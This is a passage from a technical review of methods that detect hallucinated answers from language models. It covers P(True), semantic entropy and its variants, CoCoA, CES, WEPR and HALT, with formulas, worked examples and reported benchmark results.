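| KTC | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.94 | 6% (CPU) |
| Relevance weighting, as in TokenSAR | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.91 | 6–16% (GPU) |
| Token entropy | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.89 | 3% (CPU) |

KTC's clearest advantage is speed. It takes about an eighth of the time of a CCP setup with a similar AUROC, and it needs no graphics processor. But on the hand-labelled answers, KTC improved on the AUROC of token entropy, which does not account for meaning, by only 0.007, and CCP improved on token entropy by only 0.018.

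KTC found false claims with fewer false alarms on the hand-labelled answers, where its precision was 0.78 compared with 0.70 for token entropy. But Dentan and colleagues chose its settings on those same answers. On the automatically labelled answers, which they had not used to choose the settings, KTC still beat token entropy but no longer beat CCP. Errors in the automatic labels may have hidden some of the difference.

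The Wikipedia statistics are also unreliable for some kinds of words. Dentan and colleagues had a language model list pairs of synonyms and pairs of related words that can't replace each other. The synonyms had an average compatibility of 0.86 and the related words 0.57, so the method can usually tell them apart. Among the related words, pairs of months had the lowest average, 0.24, but pairs of animals averaged 0.83, nearly as high as synonyms. KTC should therefore be better at detecting when a model is unsure of a month than when it is unsure of a species.

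The three NLI models that Dentan and colleagues used learned mainly from English text, which may make them less reliable in other languages. Using the smallest of the three lowered CCP's AUROC to 0.57 or less on the hand-labelled answers, although Fadeeva and colleagues had found an even smaller model adequate. Dentan and colleagues' smallest model has "binary" in its name, which suggests that it returns two labels instead of three. If so, it couldn't separate contradicting alternatives from neutral ones.

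### Asking the model whether its answer is true

P(True) scores an answer by how probable the model finds the judgment that it is true, rather than by the probability of its wording. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) showed a model a question with a proposed answer and asked whether the answer was (A) true or (B) false. The probability of "(A)" is the confidence score. The two options stay the same however the answer is worded, so paraphrases no longer split the probability.

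Many versions use the words "True" and "False" directly. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) adjusts for any probability that goes to other tokens:

confidence = P(True) / (P(True) + P(False))

If "True" has a probability of 0.72 and "False" has 0.18, the confidence is 0.80.

P(True) requires one extra run of the model over the question and answer, to produce a single token. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) uses "Yes" and "No" for this judgment and needs only the probabilities of the 20 most probable tokens. Because the judgment is an output token, P(True) can also score a saved answer through an interface that returns probabilities only for output tokens.

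But the software has to find the right token. *Is model self-assessment enough for diverse LVLM ensembles?* (2026) notes that some models begin with formatting marks and that reasoning models begin with a special thinking token, so it searches the reply for the first token that matches "True" or "False". *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation* instead leaves out any answer for which neither word is among the top candidates. A detector using this rule would need another way to handle those answers.

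Kadavath and colleagues tested P(True) on Anthropic models with up to 52 billion parameters, using trivia, arithmetic, missing words, math problems and code. Larger models were almost always better at judging their own answers. Answers to which the largest model gave a P(True) above 0.5 were far more likely to be correct than its answers overall. But without worked examples in the prompt, P(True) was usually close to 0.5. Adding examples mainly brought the values closer to the true success rates and did less to separate right answers from wrong ones.

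They also found that models of every size could judge answers from smaller models more easily. A model's own answers are harder to judge because it already assigns them relatively high probability, whether or not they are true.

Later results vary widely between models and tasks. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (Phalod, 2026) tested five small open models on multiple-choice questions, comparing P(True) with a score based on the average log-probability of each option's tokens. On ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult science questions, P(True) raised the AUROC of Qwen2.5-7B from 0.555 to 0.886. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, it raised the same model's AUROC only from 0.593 to 0.667, and lowered TinyLlama's from 0.562 to 0.363. With a smaller Qwen model, the AUROC on TruthfulQA was 0.548 or 0.620, depending on the wording of the request.

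TinyLlama's result is worse than guessing, meaning it tended to rate its wrong answers higher than its right ones. This can happen on TruthfulQA because a misconception the model has learned may affect both its answer and its check of that answer. Phalod also found that the total log-probability was often a stronger baseline than the average, especially on TruthfulQA. As with TokenSAR, comparing a new method only with a length-normalized score can make the method look better than it is.

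P(True) did poorly in several other tests. In the biography experiment, its AUROC was between 0.50 and 0.63, below CCP's in every case. *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* (2026) reports AUROCs between 0.51 and 0.61 for three models that answered questions about tables. One of them, a Gemini model, reached 0.81 when it stated its confidence as a number but only 0.51 with P(True).

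Training may be part of the reason. Müller and colleagues found that many models trained to follow instructions put nearly all their probability on one option in multiple-choice questions, whether or not it was correct. Kadavath and colleagues had seen similar overconfidence in a model trained on human feedback, and largely corrected it by raising the temperature to 2.5. A higher temperature makes the probabilities more realistic, but it can't improve the AUROC of P(True) when only "True" and "False" count, because it doesn't change the order of the scores.

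Kadavath and colleagues had more success when they gave the model other answers to compare with its own. They sampled five answers to a question, listed them all in the prompt, and then asked whether a particular one was true. This significantly improved P(True) on short answers but helped less with code and math solutions.

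## Sampling several answers and grouping them by meaning

A single answer's probability gives little information about the other answers the model might have given. If the question is about Australia's capital and "Canberra" has a probability of 0.30, the other 0.70 may belong mostly to longer answers that also name Canberra, or mostly to "Sydney". Top-K candidates show alternative tokens at each position, but not how the answer would have continued after them. Sampling several answers to the same question gives an estimate of how much the model's answers vary, and comparing their meanings shows whether the facts differ or only the wording.

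### Entropy over whole answers

Predictive entropy is the entropy over all the answers a model could give:

PE = −Σ P(y) ln P(y)

P(y) is the sequence probability of answer y. No one can compute this sum directly, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^50 different sequences of ten tokens. But the formula is also the average of −ln P(y), with each answer weighted by its probability. Sampling picks answers in proportion to those same probabilities, so a plain average over S sampled answers estimates the sum:

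PE ≈ −(1/S) Σ ln P(y(s))

Here y(s) is the sampled answer number s. Malinin and Gales divide each term by L(s), the number of tokens in that answer, which gives length-normalized predictive entropy:

−(1/S) Σ (1/L(s)) ln P(y(s))

If a five-token answer has a probability of 0.20 and a twenty-token answer has a probability of 0.02, the first formula gives 2.76 and the second gives 0.26. The long answer contributes more to the first result, and the short answer contributes more to the second.

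Malinin and Gales also describe an estimate that replaces each token's negative log-probability with the token entropy at its position. This estimate may be more stable with few samples because it uses the whole distribution at each step, but it requires the probabilities of the other candidate tokens.

Both estimates count paraphrases as separate answers. Rare answers can also dominate the average, as Kuhn and colleagues note, because their negative log-probabilities are very large.

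### Semantic entropy step by step

Semantic entropy merges answers that mean the same thing before measuring the spread. The version below follows Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, who revised the original method:

1. Sample several answers to the same question and record their sequence probabilities.
2. Put the question in front of each answer, because "Canberra" alone doesn't state anything that another text could imply.
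3. Start a group with the first answer. Compare each later answer with one member of every existing group, using an NLI model or a general-purpose language model to judge whether each text entails the other.
4. Add the answer to a group if the entailment holds in both directions. Otherwise, start a new group.
5. Add up the probabilities within each group, counting each distinct wording once.
6. Divide the group totals by their sum, so that they add up to 1, and compute their entropy.

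The test runs in both directions because one answer may contain more information than another. "Canberra, founded in 1913" entails "Canberra", but not vice versa, so the two answers go into separate groups.

Suppose a model gives five different answers to the question about Australia:

| Group | Sampled answers | Total probability | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | "Canberra" 0.30, "It is Canberra" 0.15, "The capital is Canberra" 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.625 |
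| Sydney | "Sydney" 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.250 |
| Melbourne | "Melbourne" 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.125 |

The totals add up to 0.80, so each share is the group's total divided by 0.80. The three entropy terms are 0.29, 0.35 and 0.26, which give a semantic entropy of 0.90. If the five answers stayed separate, the same calculation would give 1.46. The difference of 0.56 comes entirely from the three ways of naming Canberra.

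### Counting answers instead of adding probabilities

Discrete semantic entropy uses the share of sampled answers in each group instead of the answers' probabilities. Three of the five answers name Canberra, one names Sydney and one names Melbourne, so the shares are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 and the entropy is 0.95.

This version is a black-box method. It needs only the text of the answers, so it also works with models whose interfaces return no probabilities. Farquhar and colleagues introduced it because GPT-4 did not return probabilities at the time. On models that did, it performed about as well as the version that uses them. This suggests that most of the useful information in semantic entropy comes from the variation among answers, and that token probabilities add little once a detector has sampled about ten answers.

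### The dispute over group probabilities

Kuhn and colleagues originally used a different final step. They averaged the negative logarithms of the group totals, giving every group the same weight:

−(1/G) Σ ln P(group)

where G is the number of groups. For the five answers, this gives (0.69 + 1.61 + 2.30) / 3 = 1.54, compared with 0.90 for the later formula. Melbourne, with a probability of 0.10, affects the result as much as Canberra with 0.50.

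Aichberger, Schweighofer and colleagues (2024) call this estimator improper in *Semantically Diverse Language Generation for Uncertainty Estimation in Language Models*. It counts each observed group once in the average, however likely the group is. Equal weights would be valid if the groups were sampled in proportion to their probabilities, but only answers can be sampled. Aichberger and colleagues instead estimate a group's probability by the share of sampled answers in it, as discrete semantic entropy does, and report that this detects errors better.

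Farquhar and colleagues kept the probabilities but weighted each group by its share. They divided by the sum of the totals because they used length-normalized probabilities, which can add up to more than 1. However, the division leaves out answers that the model could have given but didn't. In the example, these answers have a total probability of 0.20, and dividing by 0.80 in effect splits that 0.20 between the three cities in the same proportions as the sampled answers.

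Aichberger and colleagues propose searching deliberately for meanings that random sampling can miss. Their method, semantically diverse language generation, starts with one answer and looks for tokens whose replacement would change its meaning. In "Albert Einstein proposed the theory of relativity", replacing "proposed" with "introduced" changes nothing important, but replacing "Einstein" with "Schweitzer" does. An NLI model scores how much each replacement would change the meaning, and the language model's probabilities show which replacements are likely. The language model then continues the answer from the new token.

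Answers found this way are not a random sample, so the method weights each one by

P(answer under the model) / P(answer under the search procedure)

This keeps the search from making unlikely meanings look common. Aichberger and colleagues report better detection on question answering than earlier methods, with less computation. The method requires software that lets a developer choose a token and have the model continue from it.

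### The founding experiments

Kuhn and colleagues tested semantic entropy in 2023 on OPT models with 2.7 to 30 billion parameters. They used about 8,000 questions each from TriviaQA and CoQA, and marked an answer correct if it overlapped sufficiently with a reference answer. For the largest model, they sampled ten answers to each question:

| | TriviaQA | CoQA |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC of semantic entropy | 0.83 | 0.77 |
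| AUROC of the number of groups | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Average number of groups when the model was right | 1.89 | 1.27 |
| Average number of groups when the model was wrong | 3.89 | 1.77 |

Semantic entropy did better than predictive entropy, with or without length normalization. On TriviaQA, simply counting the groups was almost as good.

Farquhar and colleagues ran a broader test on six chat models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They took 400 test questions from each of five datasets, covering trivia, general knowledge, the life sciences, Google searches and math problems. They left out the supporting passages that came with some datasets, because the models made too few mistakes with them. Each model gave one answer at a temperature of 0.1, which the researchers graded, and ten at a temperature of 1, which they used to measure uncertainty. GPT-3.5 judged entailment. The table shows the average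 over all 30 combinations of model and dataset:

| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.790 |
| P(True), with sampled answers and solved examples in the prompt | 0.698 |
| Entropy without grouping, length-normalized | 0.691 |
| Classifier trained on the model's hidden states | 0.687 |

Semantic entropy averaged between 0.78 and 0.81 across the model families and sizes. It needs no training, whereas the classifier did worse when its training questions came from a different dataset.

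Neither study compared semantic entropy with the sequence probability of the model's best single answer. Aichberger and colleagues criticize this omission in *Rethinking Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs*. The results therefore show that grouping by meaning improves an entropy score, but not that sampling several answers works better than scoring one.

Farquhar and colleagues also adapted the method to biographies that GPT-4 wrote of 21 people. They split the biographies into 150 claims and had a language model write questions that each claim could answer. They did this instead of resampling the next sentence because one version might describe a person's family and another their profession. GPT-4 gave three new answers to each question, and the researchers computed discrete semantic entropy over these answers and the original claim. Each claim's score was the average entropy across its questions.

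This beat both P(True) and simply asking the model whether the claim was likely to be true. P(True) did slightly better only after the detectors had rejected the most doubtful 20 percent of claims. The test used 150 claims from one model, which is too few to establish how well the method works on long text in general.

### How many answers to sample, and at what temperature

Kuhn and colleagues found that fewer than 20 answers were often enough, and many later studies use ten. But ten answers can easily miss an alternative. If a model gives a particular false answer 10 percent of the time, there is a 35 percent chance that it won't appear among the ten. Discrete semantic entropy is also coarse with so few answers, since it is 0 if all ten agree and at least 0.33 if one differs.

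McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, measured the effect on five open models. They used semantic entropy from 100 answers and their probabilities as a stand-in for the true value, and found that the discrete version with ten answers was too low on average. Their correction borrows from ecology, where researchers estimate how many species they have not yet seen from the number they have seen only once. One estimate of the total number of meanings is

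k × n / (n − f)

where n is the number of sampled answers, k the number of groups, and f the number of groups that contain one answer. If ten answers form four groups, two of which contain a single answer, the estimate is 4 × 10 / 8 = 5, so the model probably has one more meaning that the sample missed.

McCabe and colleagues combine this with a measure based on the similarity of the answers, and use the result to correct the entropy. For Llama 3.1 8B, the correction reduced the mean squared error from 1.68 to 0.80 on biomedical questions, which can have up to 15 reference answers, and from 0.68 to 0.45 on HotpotQA. It can't remove the error in every case, because no entropy estimator is free of bias in general (*SENECA*, 2026).

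A small sample misses more meanings when a model's possible answers vary widely, so it tends to understate uncertainty most on the questions where uncertainty is highest. This can change the AUROC, whereas lowering every score by the same amount would not. Scores from different sample sizes also can't share a threshold. In *Reducing Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Code via Semantic Triangulation* (2025), the average semantic entropy of GPT-4o's programs for 175 coding problems rose from 1.22 with five samples to 2.23 with 30, and then grew much more slowly.

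The best temperature is less clear. A low temperature may produce the same answer every time, while a high one adds mistakes that the model would rarely make in normal use. Kuhn and colleagues got the highest AUROC at 0.5. Farquhar and colleagues used 1 and did not find the method particularly sensitive to such choices. In *HACK* (2025), Mistral models produced more hallucinations with low semantic entropy at 0.5 than at 1, so a temperature of 0.5 is more likely to miss mistakes that a model tends to repeat.

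A temperature other than 1 also creates a mismatch between the two versions of semantic entropy. Interfaces typically report log-probabilities at a temperature of 1, according to *Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate*. If two one-token answers have reported probabilities of 0.60 and 0.40, a model sampling at a temperature of 0.5 produces them about 69 and 31 percent of the time. Counting the sampled answers therefore measures a different distribution from adding up their reported probabilities. Sampling at a temperature of 1 avoids the mismatch.

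### Combining an answer's probability with its agreement

Semantic entropy requires a yes-or-no decision about whether two answers mean the same thing. SentSAR, the multi-answer method from Duan and colleagues, uses a similarity score between 0 and 1 instead. For each answer j, it computes

E(j) = −ln [P(j) + (1/t) Σ g(j,k) P(k)]

The sum runs over the other sampled answers k, g(j,k) is the similarity between answers j and k, and t controls how much the other answers count. SentSAR is the average of E(j) over all the answers. An improbable wording therefore adds less uncertainty if probable answers resemble it.

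In the Australian example, suppose that two answers have a similarity of 1 if they name the same city and 0 otherwise. With t set to 1, SentSAR is 1.20, compared with 2.00 for the average negative log-probability. Duan and colleagues set t to 0.001, which multiplies the other answers' contribution by 1,000. The score can then be negative and is useful only for ranking.

With five samples per question, SentSAR averaged an AUROC of 0.727 across four chat models and two question sets, compared with 0.675 for predictive entropy and 0.653 for semantic entropy. Adding TokenSAR's token weights did not improve the average, which was 0.724. These figures again rely on grading by word overlap.

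Both SentSAR and semantic entropy measure uncertainty about the question. In the example, semantic entropy is 0.90 whether the user sees "Canberra" or "Melbourne". Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025), in *CoCoA*, argue that a detector should score the answer the user receives. They also point out that answers with the same meaning can have very different probabilities, which makes averages over them unreliable. Their method multiplies the uncertainty of the displayed answer by its average dissimilarity to M sampled answers:

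CoCoA = u × (1/M) Σ (1 − g(i))

Here u can be the negative log of the sequence probability, the average negative log-probability per token, or mean token entropy, and g(i) is the similarity between the displayed answer and sample i. Using the negative log of the sequence probability and the same five samples gives:

| Displayed answer | −ln P | Average dissimilarity | CoCoA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 1.20 | 0.4 | 0.48 |
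| Sydney | 1.61 | 0.8 | 1.29 |
| Melbourne | 2.30 | 0.8 | 1.84 |

Vashurin and colleagues tested CoCoA on three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They scored it by the prediction rejection ratio, which measures how quickly quality rises as the most uncertain outputs are removed. The version that multiplies perplexity by dissimilarity scored 0.02 to 0.04 higher than perplexity alone on question answering and 0.05 to 0.06 higher on translation. On summaries, the difference ranged from 0.01 lower to 0.04 higher.

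Because CoCoA multiplies its two parts, it is 0 whenever all the samples have a similarity of 1 to the displayed answer, no matter how improbable the answer's tokens were. Vashurin and colleagues also tried adding the parts, which would avoid this problem, but multiplying worked better in their tests.

### When every sample repeats the same falsehood

If all five answers name Sydney, semantic entropy is 0 and the false answer looks certain. This can happen when a model has learned a misconception from its training data and repeats the same error every time. Farquhar and colleagues accept this limit. They designed the method to detect confabulations, their term for wrong answers that change arbitrarily from one sample to the next. For example, a model asked which protein the cancer drug sotorasib targets might sometimes name the correct variant and sometimes a different one.

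Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *From Tokens to Semantics*, measured how often hallucinations go undetected because all the sampled answers have the same meaning. They tested GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4 and Llama 3.3 70B on up to seven datasets, using only text and log-probabilities from ordinary interfaces. All the sampled answers fell into one group for 39 to 99 percent of the questions on which the models hallucinated, depending on the dataset.

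Token probabilities could still help with these questions, since a model can repeat an answer while giving some of its tokens modest probabilities. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) gives the same reason for measuring token confidence alongside semantic entropy. Pawar and colleagues tried three ways to use it:

- TopK combines the average token entropy of the sampled answers with how much the model's confidence varies between them. It needs no labelled answers for training.
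- Gated uses semantic entropy if there are several groups, and a classifier trained on token probabilities if there is only one.
- Stacked trains one classifier on both kinds of information for every question.

The table gives AUROCs for GPT-5.4. Graded similarity is a version of semantic entropy that compares answers without sorting them into groups. Each of the last two columns shows one of several variants of its method.

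| Dataset | Semantic entropy | Graded similarity | TopK | Gated | Stacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance and law questions | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.71 |
| Ambiguous questions | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| Financial summaries | 0.49 | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.52 |
| HotpotQA | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| SQuAD | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| Long answers about company filings | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.44 | 0.73 |
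| Handwritten checks | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.80 |

With GPT-5.4, TopK beat ordinary semantic entropy on all seven datasets, even though the interface returned only one candidate per token. Across all the models, Stacked was best in nearly half the comparisons. But each dataset had only 30 to 200 questions, and on every one the best method's margin of error for GPT-5.4 overlapped with at least one competitor's.

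Gated did worse than guessing on two datasets, possibly because it mixes two scales. An entropy of 0.5 and an estimated error probability of 0.5 don't represent the same risk.

The high share of hallucinations in a single group may partly come from how Pawar and colleagues formed the groups. They used a similarity threshold instead of testing entailment, and two financial summaries can be very similar even if they give different figures. Graded similarity, computed from the same comparisons, reached 0.75 on the summaries, so the answers differed in ways that the grouping missed.

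Token probabilities also miss some of these hallucinations. Among questions where the model hallucinated and its answers formed one group, between 21 and 56 percent had a lower TopK score than the typical question answered correctly. When a model repeats a falsehood and gives every token in it a high probability, neither kind of score will reveal the error.

### Cost and mistakes in grouping

Sampling ten answers means generating about ten times as much text as for one, and the detector must also compare the answers. If all ten have different meanings, there are 45 pairs to test in both directions, which takes 90 runs of the NLI model. Kuhn and colleagues say that this model is small and that most answers fall into a few groups, so far fewer comparisons are usually needed. In a timing test by Duan and colleagues, generating five answers took 5.28 seconds, and computing semantic entropy from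 them took another 1.50 seconds.

Sampling fewer answers reduces computation time. In the same test, SentSAR took 2.64 seconds with two answers and had a higher AUROC than semantic entropy with five. But generating even two answers may take too long for a chatbot that has to reply immediately, and *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models* (2025) warns that CoCoA may require too much computation where delays matter.

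Grouping is also less reliable for long answers. Kuhn and colleagues checked 300 answers by hand and found that their entailment test was right 92.7 percent of the time on TriviaQA and 95.5 percent on CoQA, where answers are short. For 120 questions whose answers averaged more than 20 tokens, Duan and colleagues judged 36.7 percent of the entailment predictions undesirable. They don't define "undesirable" precisely, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but long answers give the NLI model more details that can differ.

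Correct entailment judgments can still produce unhelpful groups. Farquhar and colleagues describe a question about when a television service launched. Some answers gave only 1998 and others gave 1 October 1998, so the method put them in different groups and wrongly flagged the answer.

Graded similarity avoids such all-or-nothing decisions, but it can score two conflicting answers as similar. Splitting a long answer into claims, as in the biography experiment, makes comparisons easier but requires generating several new answers for every claim.

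### Whether the most probable answer is enough

Aichberger and colleagues argue in *Rethinking Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs* that a detector may not need to sample. Their score is the negative log-probability of the greedy answer, without length normalization. They justify it by its basis in scoring rules and by arguing that the probability of the best answer is easier to estimate than an entropy.

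They derive the number of random samples that would guarantee an estimate within an error ε, with a probability of 1 − δ. To estimate the log-probability of the best answer, it is enough to have

N ≥ ln(1/δ) / P

where P is the total probability of all answers whose log-probability is within ε of the best one. For predictive entropy, the corresponding bound is

N ≥ R² ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

where R is the range of possible log-probabilities. Suppose P is 0.3, R is 20, ε is 0.5 and δ is 0.05. Ten samples are enough for the first estimate, while the second bound requires almost 3,000. The second figure is a worst-case guarantee, so far fewer samples may do in practice. It also applies to entropy over wordings, and entropy over a few meanings should be easier to estimate.

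Aichberger and colleagues then compared their score with entropies from ten sampled answers. They used six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and three sets of questions, and averaged over 18 combinations of model, answer length and grading method:

| Score | Answers needed | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Negative log-probability of the greedy answer | 1 | 0.721 |
| Discrete semantic entropy | 10 | 0.707 |
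| Semantic entropy, length-normalized | 10 | 0.703 |
| Semantic entropy | 10 | 0.690 |
| Predictive entropy | 10 | 0.677 |

The single-answer score was best in 13 of the 18 combinations, including 10 of the 12 with short answers but only three of the six with full sentences. For the instruction-trained Llama 70B, its AUROC on full sentences was 0.56, compared with 0.60 for discrete semantic entropy. Its lead on short answers depended partly on how answers were graded. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama without instruction training, the lead over the best entropy measure was 0.020 when answers were graded by word overlap, but 0.007 when another language model graded them.

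These results are a strong reason to try the single-answer score first when answers are only a few words long, since it takes much less computation and did at least as well in most of the tests. The reason is weaker for full sentences, because a true answer can be worded in many more ways. Aichberger and colleagues acknowledge that their score doesn't account for meaning. They also describe a version that does, using the probability of the most likely meaning instead of the most likely wording. In the Australian example, the most likely meaning is Canberra, with a normalized probability of 0.625. But estimating this probability requires sampling several answers, so this version loses the savings in computation.

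## Detectors that read the whole sequence of probabilities

If an interface returns 20 candidates per token, a 40-token answer has 800 log-probabilities, which a simple score such as mean token entropy reduces to one number. Researchers have built detectors that use more of the information in the sequence, and most of these are trained on labelled answers. They usually beat simple scores on data like their training data, but often lose that advantage on a new model or task.

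### What an average leaves out

An average can hide one very uncertain token among many easy ones, and it ignores token order. An answer whose entropy falls steadily from 0.60 to 0 has the same mean as one whose entropy rises steadily from 0 to 0.60.

The order of the probabilities seems to contain useful information. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) examined the reasoning that five models wrote before answering. When the final answer was wrong, most measures of uncertainty were higher and fell less as the reasoning went on.

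The evidence on sudden spikes is less encouraging. *REWIND* (2026) compared three summaries of token entropy on MATH500, a set of math problems: the mean, the highest value, and the largest increase from one token to the next. The mean best separated wrong solutions from right ones, with an AUROC of 0.746. Spikes may still add useful information when combined with the mean.

A detector can keep more of the sequence by computing a few extra summaries. *TRACE* (2026) uses the variance of the token entropies and the slope of a line fitted to them as baselines. Pawar and colleagues trained classifiers that also use the entropy of the last token and the share of tokens that were not the model's first choice.

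### Comparing an answer with a reference distribution

The Calibrated Entropy Score (CES), which Villani and colleagues published in May 2026, combines the mean and the maximum token entropy. It works in three steps:

1. Collect answers from the model and pool the entropies of all their tokens. One version uses only answers that a judge has marked correct, and another uses all of them.
2. For any entropy z, let F(z) be the share of pooled tokens with an entropy of z or less.
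3. Score a new answer by

CES = √(F(mean entropy) × F(maximum entropy))

The score lies between 0 and 1, and a higher value means more uncertainty. In the invented example about Australia's capital, the false answer has a mean entropy of 0.35 and a maximum of 1.29, and the true answer has 0.72 and 1.38. Suppose F is 0.80 at 0.35, 0.90 at 0.72, 0.96 at 1.29 and 0.97 at 1.38. CES is then 0.88 for the false answer and 0.93 for the true one, so the false answer still looks safer. Because F never falls as entropy rises, an answer with both the higher mean and the higher maximum can never have the lower CES, whatever reference answers are chosen.

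Villani and colleagues tested ten models on eight sets of questions, with up to 500 answers in each of the 80 combinations. They compared the entropies of all tokens in correct answers with those of all tokens in hallucinated ones, and the two distributions differed significantly in 72 combinations. After they subtracted each group's mean, the distributions differed in all 80, so their shapes differed as well as their averages.

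These differences were small, however, and a detector has only one answer's tokens to work with, not thousands. CES did almost no better than an average:

| Score | Median AUROC |
|---|---|
| CES | 0.653 |
| Perplexity | 0.652 |
| Mean token entropy | 0.652 |
| Answer length | 0.562 |
| Test of the answer's whole entropy distribution against the reference | 0.555 |

The researchers built the reference from the same answers they tested, which could have inflated the results of the version that uses labels. But the version without labels had the same median AUROC, so a developer can use CES without labelling anything.

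Villani and colleagues also prove a limit on false alarms. They assume that the token entropies of correct answers are independent draws from a single distribution, with mean μ₀. If a detector flags answers with a CES above √F(μ), for some μ greater than μ₀, the chance of flagging a correct answer of m tokens is at most

exp(−2m(μ − μ₀)² / (ln d)²)

where d is the number of candidates used to compute the entropy. Suppose μ is 0.5 above μ₀. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the limit is 93 percent for a twenty-token answer and 69 percent for a hundred-token answer, which is too high to be useful. With 20 candidates per token, the limits are 33 percent and 0.4 percent. The guarantee is therefore only informative for fairly long answers and short candidate lists.

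A second part of the proof shows that CES will catch almost every hallucination if answers are long enough. This requires the independence assumption, and it requires hallucinated answers to contain some entropies higher than any in correct answers. Villani and colleagues checked the independence assumption by measuring the correlation between neighboring tokens' entropies, and the median was only 0.06. But the assumption also implies that correct answers to easy and hard questions have the same distribution of entropies, which this check doesn't test. An AUROC of 0.65 is far below the near-perfect detection that the theory predicts for long answers.

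### Giving each candidate rank its own weight

*Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate* proposed two scores in September 2025. The Entropy Production Rate (EPR) is mean token entropy computed from the top-K candidates. The weighted version, WEPR, learns from labelled answers how much the entropy at each rank should count.

The ranks matter because very different distributions can have nearly the same entropy. Two candidates with a probability of 0.50 each give an entropy of 0.69, while one candidate at 0.86 and seven at 0.02 each give 0.68. All the entropy comes from the top two candidates in the first case, but 69 percent comes from the third to the eighth in the second. EPR treats these positions as almost equal, but WEPR can learn that one is a stronger sign of hallucination than the other.

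WEPR first computes the contribution of the candidate at rank k and position t:

s(k,t) = −p(k,t) ln p(k,t)

For each rank, it then takes the mean and the maximum of this contribution over all positions in the answer. The score is a weighted sum of these values:

WEPR = b + Σ β(k) × mean s(k,t) + Σ γ(k) × max s(k,t)

Logistic regression, a standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome, fits the constant b and the weights β(k) and γ(k). It also converts the score into an estimated probability that the answer is correct. With 15 candidates, it has only 31 values to learn, so hundreds or thousands of labelled answers are enough.

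The researchers used TriviaQA to train a separate WEPR detector for each of four open models with 8 to 24 billion parameters. They then applied each detector, without retraining, to the same model's answers on two other tasks. HalluDetect is an earlier detector that also learns from token probabilities.

| Average AUROC | EPR | HalluDetect | WEPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.774 | 0.819 | 0.843 |
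| WebQuestions, another set of short factual questions | 0.653 | 0.675 | 0.693 |
| Missing pages from a financial report | 0.820 | 0.846 | 0.869 |

WEPR's lead over EPR shrank from 0.07 on TriviaQA to 0.04 on WebQuestions. For the financial test, the researchers wrote 50 questions about one 81-page report and had the models answer with and without the relevant pages. The detector had to recognize the answers written without them. This would help a service detect failed document searches, but it doesn't show how well WEPR detects false statements about a report.

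WEPR can also score single tokens, using the constant and the β weights, so an interface could highlight doubtful words while the model is still writing. At least three annotators judged each of 334 token-level samples, and a majority found the scores acceptable in 78 percent of the samples. The researchers warn that the method also flags hesitation about phrasing, especially at the start of an answer.

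### Following the order of the tokens

CES and WEPR would give an answer the same score if someone shuffled its positions. HALT, which Shapiro and colleagues introduced in February 2026, treats the log-probabilities as a time series, like a sequence of temperature readings. At each position it uses 25 numbers. Twenty are the log-probabilities of the written token and its 19 most probable alternatives. The other five are:

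- the average of the 20 log-probabilities
- the rank of the written token
- the entropy of the 20 candidates
- the entropy of the alternatives without the written token
- the change since the previous token in how evenly probability is split between the written token and its strongest rival

A recurrent neural network processes these numbers one position at a time, keeping a summary of the earlier ones. HALT runs one such network from the start of the answer and another from the end, so the result at each position can depend on the positions before and after it. It then averages the results at the 15 percent of positions with the strongest internal response and converts the average into a probability of hallucination. The network has about 5 million parameters.

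Shapiro and colleagues trained HALT on about 60,000 labelled answers from four kinds of task (chat, question answering, summarization and describing data in words). They tested it on these and six other kinds, including math, code and world knowledge. The table gives macro-F1, the average of a detector's F1 scores for hallucinated and faithful answers. Each F1 score combines precision, the share of answers the detector labels as that type that really are, with recall, the share of all answers of that type that it labels correctly.

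| Detector | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Decision trees using summary statistics | 0.418 |
| Logistic regression using summary statistics | 0.430 |
| Random guessing in proportion to the labels | 0.507 |
| Transformer using the same sequence as HALT | 0.618 |
| Classifier using only text | 0.619 |
| HALT | 0.670 |

Shapiro and colleagues conclude that summary statistics discard important information about how uncertainty changes over time. The gap of 0.24 between HALT and logistic regression probably overstates the loss, because both summary-based detectors did worse than random guessing. Each detector had a single threshold for ten very different tasks, and several simple scores assigned nearly every answer in a task to the same class. HALT also receives every token's values, while the summary-based detectors receive only a few statistics. Retraining HALT on shuffled tokens would show more directly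 how much order matters.

The comparison with the text classifier is more informative because it and HALT were trained on the same labelled answers. The classifier nearly matched HALT on chat but fell well behind on several tasks that neither was trained on. On algorithmic problems, for example, HALT scored 0.77 and the text classifier 0.43. The probabilities therefore contain information that this classifier couldn't get from the words.

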